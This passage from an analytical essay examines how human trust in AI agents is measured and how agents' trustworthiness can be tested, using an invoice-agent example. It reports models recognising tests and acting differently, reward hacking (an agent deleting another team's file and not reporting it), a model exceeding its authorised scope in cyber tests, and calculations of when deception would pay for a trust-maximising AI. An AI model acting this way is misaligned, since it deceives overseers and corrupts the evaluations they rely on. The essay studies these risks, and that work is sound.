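| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

In the first row, 15.5 per cent of people reported an error where there was none. If the same share of those who missed the omission also reported an error by guessing, only about 28 per cent really noticed it.

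Agreement and trust had a correlation of 0.82. Reporting an error had a correlation of −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust. Park and colleagues conclude that people's trust mostly follows whether they like the verdict, and describe it as decoupled from scrutiny. "Decoupled" seems too strong, because people who saw an error trusted the system less, as they should, and average trust fell by one point when the reasoning contained an invented detail. The problem is that some people did not notice the errors.

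The tone of the reasoning gives better evidence that the measures can give different results. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", cut the odds that people reported an error by about two fifths compared with neutral wording, but had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. A developer who used only a trust questionnaire would have missed the drop in error reporting.

Asking about errors also prompts people to look for them, which a normal screen doesn't do. The question always came before the trust rating, so someone who had just reported an error may have given a lower rating to be consistent. The study used moral verdicts, on which people can reasonably disagree with the benchmark's answer, so the correlation between agreement and trust may be lower for invoices.

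### One score from several measures

Combining measures into one running score could help an agent react when someone trusts it too much. CRiDiT, built by Ding and colleagues, attempts this in a chatbot. After each answer, the user accepts or rejects it and gives four ratings. The program uses Jøsang's subjective logic to turn the decision and the ratings into opinions, then combines them into a trust score with weights of about 85 and 15 per cent respectively. A hidden observer marks the chatbot's good and bad answers, and the program uses these marks to score the chatbot's trustworthiness. If the two scores differ by more than a set threshold, the program shows a warning, and the observer can have the chatbot correct or explain itself.

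Only 15 people took part, five each on hiring, finance and law, over 144 steps. That is enough to see how the system behaves but not to learn much about people. Ding and colleagues say as much, and are candid about what went wrong:

- The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general-knowledge test. The trust score started at 0.658 on average, from a questionnaire. Every session therefore began with a diagnosis of undertrust before anyone had typed a word.
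- Questions about privacy worries and risk aversion counted in the wrong direction, so more worried people started with higher trust scores.
- The trustworthiness score changed before the user saw the faulty answer, and the trust score only afterwards. The program could thus record overtrust when the user hadn't yet had a chance to react.
- With thresholds between 0.06 and 0.08, the scores called for action on 103 of the 144 steps.

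The observers recorded 25 drops in the chatbot's quality, and the trust score did not change after 16 of them. Participants may have missed the fault or thought it unimportant, or the score may have been too crude to register their reaction. A single number can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving acceptance so much weight makes the problem worse, because accepting an answer without reading all of it raises the score just as careful approval does. One participant said of the chatbot's long risk analyses, "I do not have the energy to read everything".

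The trustworthiness score is no more reliable, since it depends on an observer's judgement and on weights that the researchers chose by trial and error. A gap between the trust and trustworthiness scores may mean that the person misjudges the machine, or only that the two scales don't match. The question raised at the start, whether an attitude and a capability can be measured on one scale, therefore matters in practice here.

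### Trust as supervision saved

Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) measures trustworthiness by past performance rather than by attitudes. It concerns artificial agents that deal with each other, such as programs that buy and sell, and assumes that they are rational and have no feelings. An agent's trustworthiness for a task is its share of successes at similar tasks. Other agents consider it trustworthy if that share is above a threshold, which a designer can set or the agents can derive from the average performance of all the agents. The threshold must at least be high enough that giving another agent the task is no worse than doing it oneself. An agent with no record cannot be trusted yet, so two strangers at first deal with each other without trust.

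If the threshold depends on the average, an agent can stop counting as trustworthy just because the others have improved. Such a threshold is sensible for choosing among suppliers but odd for describing a single supplier. The success share also ignores the length of the record, which mattered a great deal for the owner's decision about checking.

Trust itself, in Taddeo's model, belongs to the dealings between agents. A purchase with trust is one in which the buyer spends less effort, because it leaves the work to the seller and doesn't supervise it. If x is the share of its resources that the buyer uses, the level of trust is

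y = (1 − 2x)³

Other odd powers are allowed. A higher power represents a friendlier setting, where agents face less danger and supervision is a stronger sign of a lack of trust.

| Resources used, x | Trust, y | With a power of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.512 | −0.328 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

Taddeo stipulates nearly all of this, including the cube, the range from −1 to 1 and the neutral point at one half, rather than deriving it from data or other assumptions. The substantive idea is that trust saves resources, and any falling curve would express it. Taddeo also doesn't mention that the power makes a friendlier setting lower y at x = 0.1, as intended, but raise it at x = 0.9. Heavy supervision among friends therefore counts as less distrust than the same supervision among strangers, which seems backwards.

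The formula gives strange results for the owner, because y changes with the price of a check even when her opinion of the agent stays the same. Suppose x is the cost of checking a payment as a share of the 40 dollars of staff time that the payment saves. With a 5-dollar check on every payment, x is 0.125 and y is 0.42. If the check costs 20 dollars, it is still worth making at her estimate of 0.913, but y drops to zero. If it costs 36 dollars, she does better to stop checking, so x becomes zero and y rises to 1.

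Taddeo designed the formula for software whose criteria are known. For people, Taddeo keeps only the looser idea that trust makes a relation advantageous to the trustor. One example is a man who picks a bank at random and lets it pay his bills because he doesn't want to think about them. Under the formula, he would count as trusting the bank completely, but a measure of trust should distinguish between trusting a bank and no longer caring.

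### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

If supervision shows a lack of trust, people should supervise a good agent less as they get to know it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on this from Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software. New users let it run without approving any action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. But interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.)

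Experienced users trust the agent more by the first figure and less by the second. Anthropic interprets both figures as a change in how users supervise the agent, from approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting it run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations, several of which Anthropic gives. The product asked for approval by default, so part of the change may come from people finding the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Selection probably contributes too. The approval figures cover people who had signed up within about the previous five months, and reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five a day, so people who disliked the agent had presumably left long before that point.

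Users don't always interrupt an agent because they doubt it. Anthropic had Claude itself classify the reasons for interruptions. By its classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and users had enough help to carry on alone in 7 per cent.

Experienced users thus supervise differently, but it is unclear whether they supervise less. Applying Taddeo's formula would require the time they spend supervising, and Anthropic counted sessions and turns. A user who watches the agent for a minute spends as long as one who approves twenty actions at three seconds each, but the watching does not appear in these figures. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering as separate practices. A user who lets the agent run all afternoon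 and reads every changed line in the evening would have the same approval figures as one who never reads any.

Approvals are a weak measure of attention, let alone trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. These were the same users and the same agent, so a general level of trust can't explain both figures. Users' answers depend on what the agent is asking, and they may reject a plan only because they want something changed.

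The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a plainly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. It seems more likely that the testers got used to clicking than that their trust in the agent grew that much in one sitting. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and has since made that check the default on several plans. Comparing approval figures from before and after that change therefore can't show whether users' trust has changed.

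Developers' accounts support this. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. Asked about giving agents more autonomy, 66 per cent of those who answered wanted reliable work, and 59 per cent wanted agents with limits, visible actions or changes they could undo. One wanted control over what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action". Such limits might soon lead that developer to supervise very little, even if their opinion of the agent had not improved.

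### Whether the measures capture trust

Measures of trust often disagree, partly because they are noisy. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a single choice has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. Researchers who find a weak link between what people say and what they do should therefore check how noisy each measure is before concluding that attitudes don't matter.

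The rest of the disagreement between the measures is probably real. If Lee and See are right that behaviour has causes besides attitudes, a perfect correlation between reported trust and behaviour would be suspicious. Averaging the measures is therefore unwise. If the owner reports high trust but checks everything, a researcher learns more by asking why than by recording a medium score.

Laboratory experiments may also fail to capture trust, because trust involves vulnerability and participants are rarely vulnerable. The people who watched Zahedi and colleagues' block-stacking robot had nothing to lose if it failed, and Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code. Small payments help, but losing a dollar is much less serious than losing a supplier. Trust also depends on who bears the risk. Everett and colleagues note that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for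 themselves.

Raising the apparent stakes does not fully solve this. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed a robot towards an exit, although it had just guided half of them badly. They may have trusted the robot, but they may also have trusted the university to keep them safe. An experimenter can't easily remove trust in the university without putting people in actual danger, so researchers also need records from real use, even though the behaviour in those records can have other explanations too.

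Surveys about "AI" reach thousands of people but don't specify what the AI is supposed to do. In a survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but people trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. Anyone who answers the general question has to choose which use of AI, or mix of uses, to think about.

Average trust scores may differ between countries because people have different kinds of AI in mind. Suppose people everywhere would give medical AI 70 points out of 100 and chatbots 50. If 80 per cent of people in one country think of medical AI and the rest think of chatbots, the country's average is 66. If the shares are reversed in another country, its average is 54, although trust in each kind of AI is the same in both countries. One review found national averages from about 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia.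 It is hard to say how much of that gap reflects trust, because people in different countries also use rating scales differently.

Everett and colleagues suggest that higher trust in some countries could partly reflect confidence that the government will regulate AI well, rather than trust in the machines. Such a survey may be useful to a minister, but a firm that wants to know whether its bookkeepers trust the invoice agent has to ask them about that agent and those invoices.

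## Testing whether an agent deserves trust

Even careful measurements of the bookkeepers' trust in the invoice agent describe only the bookkeepers. To learn whether the agent deserves that trust, somebody has to study the agent. The obvious way is to run it on a batch of invoices and count the failures.

### Tests without a failure

The owner can stop checking payments if fewer than 1.25 per cent of them go wrong. If the agent fails at a rate q and its runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.0125, this chance first falls below 5 per cent at 239 runs. So if an agent completes 239 runs without a failure, either its failure rate is below 1.25 per cent or it has been lucky in a way that happens less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates the number of runs needed as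 3 divided by the failure rate to rule out, which gives 240 here.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 239 | 367 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Testing of this kind is impractical for rare disasters. To show that the chance of a ruinous payment is below one in a million, the owner would need about three million runs without one. A limit on the size of payments would protect her sooner.

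The test also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails in 0.5 per cent of payments has only a 30 per cent chance of completing 239 runs without a failure. If the owner allows one failure, she needs 378 runs, and this agent's chance of passing rises to 44 per cent. She has to choose the allowance before the test starts, because extending the test after each failure until the result is good enough makes a bad agent more likely to pass. Testing ten versions and reporting only the one that passed, as a vendor might, has the same effect. Even if all ten fail in 1.25 per cent of runs, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes the 239-run test.

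An agent that passes at 95 per cent confidence is not necessarily 95 per cent likely to be good enough. Suppose that out of 1,000 agents on the market, 900 fail in 1.5 per cent of payments and 100 fail in 0.5 per cent. About 24 of the first group and 30 of the second will pass the test, so about 45 per cent of the agents that pass are too unreliable. (The earlier estimate from a record of payments came to nearly the same number of runs, 238, but it started from a uniform prior.)

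All this assumes that the owner notices every failure. If her staff catch four in five, she needs 299 clean runs instead of 239.

### When use stops resembling the test

A test without failures, like a record of past payments, is evidence about later performance only if the same agent does similar work and behaves as it did before.

New versions of the agent break the first condition. If the owner tests the agent on 240 past invoices and pays 5 dollars to check each result, the test costs 1,200 dollars. An agent that fails in 0.5 per cent of payments then saves her 3 dollars on each payment she leaves unchecked, so she recovers the cost after 400 payments. At 100 invoices a month, the agent would have to stay unchanged for four months, which is a long time at the current pace of new releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company,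 has reports on five models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026.

Test results can become unreliable when the tasks change, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 12 of the 240 test invoices came from new suppliers and the agent handled all 12 correctly. The owner can then be 95 per cent confident only that the agent fails on less than about 22 per cent of such invoices. This hardly matters while new suppliers are rare. But if the firm expands and half its invoices come from new suppliers, the overall failure rate could be as high as about 11 per cent, and the owner would have had no warning of this from her test.

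An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), an account of the model's abilities and safety, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. *Beyond Black-Box Testing* (2026), which discusses the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, says leading models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its assessment that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

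More testing does not solve this. Suppose an agent fails in 5 per cent of real payments, but recognises nine tests in ten and makes no mistakes in those. Its failure rate in testing is 0.5 per cent, the same as that of the good agent above, so it has the same 30 per cent chance of passing. Further runs would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 per cent. This is another reason to check real payments at random, without the agent knowing which.

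Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it hard to say why a newer model did better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs when Britain's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability, with effects on real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they improved because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but may not if it came from recognising the test.

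The 9 runs in 43 also can't be read as a rate for ordinary use, because the testers deliberately gave the model internet access and it ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

### What a cheating rate shows

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose, or breaks a limit it should have respected. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

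| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In this table, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra on these scenarios, and sampling error can't explain the difference. Rankings of models with closer rates are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. That is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, which is fewer runs than the owner needs for her own test.

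It would be a mistake for the owner to choose GPT-6.2 Astra and stop checking just because its 0.8 per cent is below her threshold of 1.25 per cent. The benchmark counts only cheating, so it leaves out honest errors such as misreading a handwritten amount. The figure is also uncertain. If it came from one run in 125, the true rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Gray Swan must have run some scenarios more than five times, because another model's 1.1 per cent can't come from 125 runs. But repeated runs of one scenario tend to go the same way, so they add less information than new scenarios would.

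The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. An agent with a rate of 4 per cent could cheat now and then in every scenario, or always in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second agent would be safe for a firm whose work never resembles that one scenario, but useless for a firm whose work always does.

The tracker also shows that a result for one model or task is a poor guide to another. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Faisal reports that the ranking changes on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest against these attacks. An invoice agent reads suppliers' emails all day, so the prompt injection ranking may be more relevant to the owner than the one for cheating.

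Counting cases of cheating is difficult too. UK AISI, the institute that tested Mythos 5, uses an automated monitor to search the records of runs for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the same caveat for its own tool's figures. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This gives an accurate count for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

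How often a model cheats doesn't show how much harm each case does. The Decoder, a news site, reports UK AISI's warning that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same. The site also describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out, so a model can evidently know a rule and still break it.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in the table and is also the model whose system card reports more signs of recognising evaluations. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Astra's 0.8 per cent rate could reflect good training, recognition of the test, or both.

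### "It cannot" and "it will not"

An agent may be safe because it cannot do harm or because it could but would not. This follows the distinction between competence and willingness beliefs, except that here competence makes the agent dangerous.

Anthropic relied on both reasons in August 2026 when it assessed the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not intend. It argued that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, a form of "it cannot". Separately, it argued that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, a form of "it will not". It also claimed that safeguards would limit the damage if a model did act on unintended aims.

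Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

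If the risk of sabotage is low because models probably lack the ability to carry it out, it can rise without any change in their aims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance that a model could carry out some catastrophic sabotage unnoticed, and a 10 per cent chance that a model able to do so would try. The risk is 0.2 per cent. If the next model almost certainly has the ability and the chance that it would try is still 10 per cent, the risk rises to nearly 10 per cent.

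Good behaviour by the weaker model does little to lower the 10 per cent. An invoice agent that cannot edit the payment log will leave it intact whether or not it is honest, so years of intact logs are no evidence of its honesty. The first real evidence comes when the agent can edit the log, which is also when a dishonest agent could start doing damage.

As agents improve, it also becomes harder to show that they cannot do something, even while they still cannot. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Partly from other evidence, it still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR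 that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Two parties with a great deal of evidence could agree about the danger and still be unsure how capable the models were.

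An agent's failure at a task shows that it is unable to do the task only if it tried. An agent that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could hold back, so the evidence that it cannot do harm partly depends on the assumption that it will not.

An agent may also be unable to do something because an external control blocks it. If the bank refuses payments to unapproved accounts, the agent can't send money to them, however skilled it is at paying invoices. This protection lasts longer than one based on the agent's lack of skill, but a more capable agent may find a way to get an account approved.

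### Evidence from the design, the company and outsiders

Testing an agent also leaves out its developer. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who trusts an AI assistant is also trusting its developer, so users need to consider the competence and alignment of both. A competent assistant can do what it is supposed to do, and an aligned one serves the user's values and interests. The developer needs the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to do so.

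The developer's motives matter because its interests may differ from the user's. Someone might think of a holiday-booking assistant as a friend who knows their tastes, when the developer has designed it to favour hotels and airlines that paid for access. A test for accidental misalignment would not detect this bias, because the assistant is doing what its developer intended. Users can rarely find out for themselves what an assistant optimises for or which safety checks it went through. A friendly manner makes this worse because it can lead people to assume that the assistant shares their interests.

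Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels. Design covers how the developer builds and evaluates the assistant, including how people interact with it. Organisational practice covers the steps by which the company shows that it is trustworthy. Third-party governance covers the rules and outside bodies that oversee both. For the invoice agent, the evidence might include:

| | Competence | Alignment |
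|---|---|---|
| Design | Results on invoices like the firm's | What the agent does when a supplier asks it to break the payment rules |
| Company practice | Whether the vendor tests each update and announces it | Whether the vendor earns commission from suppliers for early payment |
| Outside oversight | Whether an auditor has repeated the vendor's tests | Whether a regulator can penalise a vendor that acts against its customers |

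They argue that design alone is not enough, partly because some behaviour appears only with unusual inputs, and partly because developers can't foresee every use. Assistants will also meet other people's assistants. Two may compete for the same concert tickets, or have to agree on a restaurant when their users want different food, and testing either one alone would not show how they interact.

Manzini and colleagues, all at Google when they wrote this, describe such evidence as a signal of trustworthiness but not full proof. They call trust justified when it is reasonable given the user's evidence. An owner may therefore be justified in trusting an agent that passed a sound test but turns out to be bad.

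The levels support one another only if they are reasonably independent. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so the veto seems to have done no harm here. But when a developer can veto reviews, readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones it has blocked. The terms for METR's November review were better. METR saw extensive private data, and although Anthropic could remove non-public information, METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

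This leaves the owner relying partly on the auditors, whom she can't easily check either. She still gains something if an auditor loses more from a false report than the vendor does from a faulty agent.

### An AI with trust as its goal

Manzini and colleagues want developers to earn trust by showing that their systems deserve it. In 2022 two researchers instead considered giving the AI itself the goal of maximising the total trust that human adults place in it over time. They asked whether this goal would favour honesty over deception.

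Trust usually takes a long time to build, but one exposed lie can destroy it. People still deceive each other because they mostly want trust as a means to something else, and only for a while. A scammer needs it until the money arrives, and a politician may need it until the election. An AI that wanted trust for its own sake would lose all its future trust if people caught it lying, but it could stay honest indefinitely. Honesty would also help it cooperate with people and other systems. Such an AI might even promote education and fight corruption, because people trust more readily in an honest society.

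The argument depends on how likely discovery is and how much the AI cares about the future. The proposal includes no figures, but suppose honesty earns a trust level of 0.6 every year. Deception earns 0.9 a year until people find out, and nothing afterwards. If each year counts d times as much as the one before, and h is the yearly chance of discovery, then

total from honesty = 0.6 ÷ (1 − d)

total from deception = 0.9 ÷ (1 − d(1 − h))

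| | d = 0.99 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 60 | 6.0 |
| Deception, 10% chance of discovery | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Deception, 1% chance of discovery | 45 | 8.3 |
| Deception, 0.1% chance of discovery | 82 | 8.9 |
| Deception, never discovered | 90 | 9.0 |

The last row describes the most serious objection. An AI might become so good at deception that people could not see through it, just as a dog cannot see through its owner's tricks. The proposers accept this possibility, but reply that the AI would probably have to be honest for some time before it reached that point, and that it is unclear what would then make it switch. Based on the table, it may switch once the chance of discovery is low enough for deception to earn more trust than honesty.

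Another critic doubted that getting caught lying reduces trust as much as the proposal assumes, since people often keep supporting a leader who has lied to them. One of the proposers replied that such followers don't believe everything the leader says, but trust the leader to serve their interests. This explains the followers' loyalty, but it weakens the case for honesty, because people could likewise trust an AI to serve their interests after catching it lying. If an exposed liar keeps a trust level of 0.5, deception with a 1 per cent chance of discovery is worth about 70 at d = 0.99, while honesty is still worth 60.

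Trust is also a poor proxy for what people want from an AI, because any measure of it can rise for the wrong reasons. An AI judged by surveys could bribe or threaten the respondents. The proposers suggest combining surveys with records of whether people follow the AI's advice, and counting only the trust of clear-minded adults who are free from pressure. But people follow advice for reasons other than trust. The proposers concede that a sound definition of trust is the hard part and that they don't have one. They also consider requiring the AI to maximise trust "while always being honest". With a workable definition of honesty, though, the honesty requirement would provide most of the protection, and it could be added to other goals just as well.

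An AI may be dangerous if it gives the future too little weight or too much, and there may be no value of d that avoids both dangers. At d = 0.9, honesty is the AI's better option only if the yearly chance of a lie being discovered is above 5.6 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at d = 0.99, so a short-sighted AI has more reason to lie. But an AI that cares greatly about the distant future might, in the proposers' example, imprison everyone alive to prevent wars, because later generations would be grateful. The proposers suggest giving future trust less weight, but do not say how much less.

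One critic imagined an AI that wins high trust and then kills everyone, so that its rating can never fall. The proposers answered that the goal adds up trust over time and counts only living people, which gives the AI a reason to keep them alive. The critic replied that an imperfect AI could still settle on a strategy that merely looks better than the nearest alternatives, and the proposers agreed.

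A vendor that trained its invoice agent on customers' ratings would give it a crude version of the same goal, one that extends no further than the next rating. The owner seldom sees how the agent works, so she would probably rate an agent that invents missing orders the same as one that looks for them.
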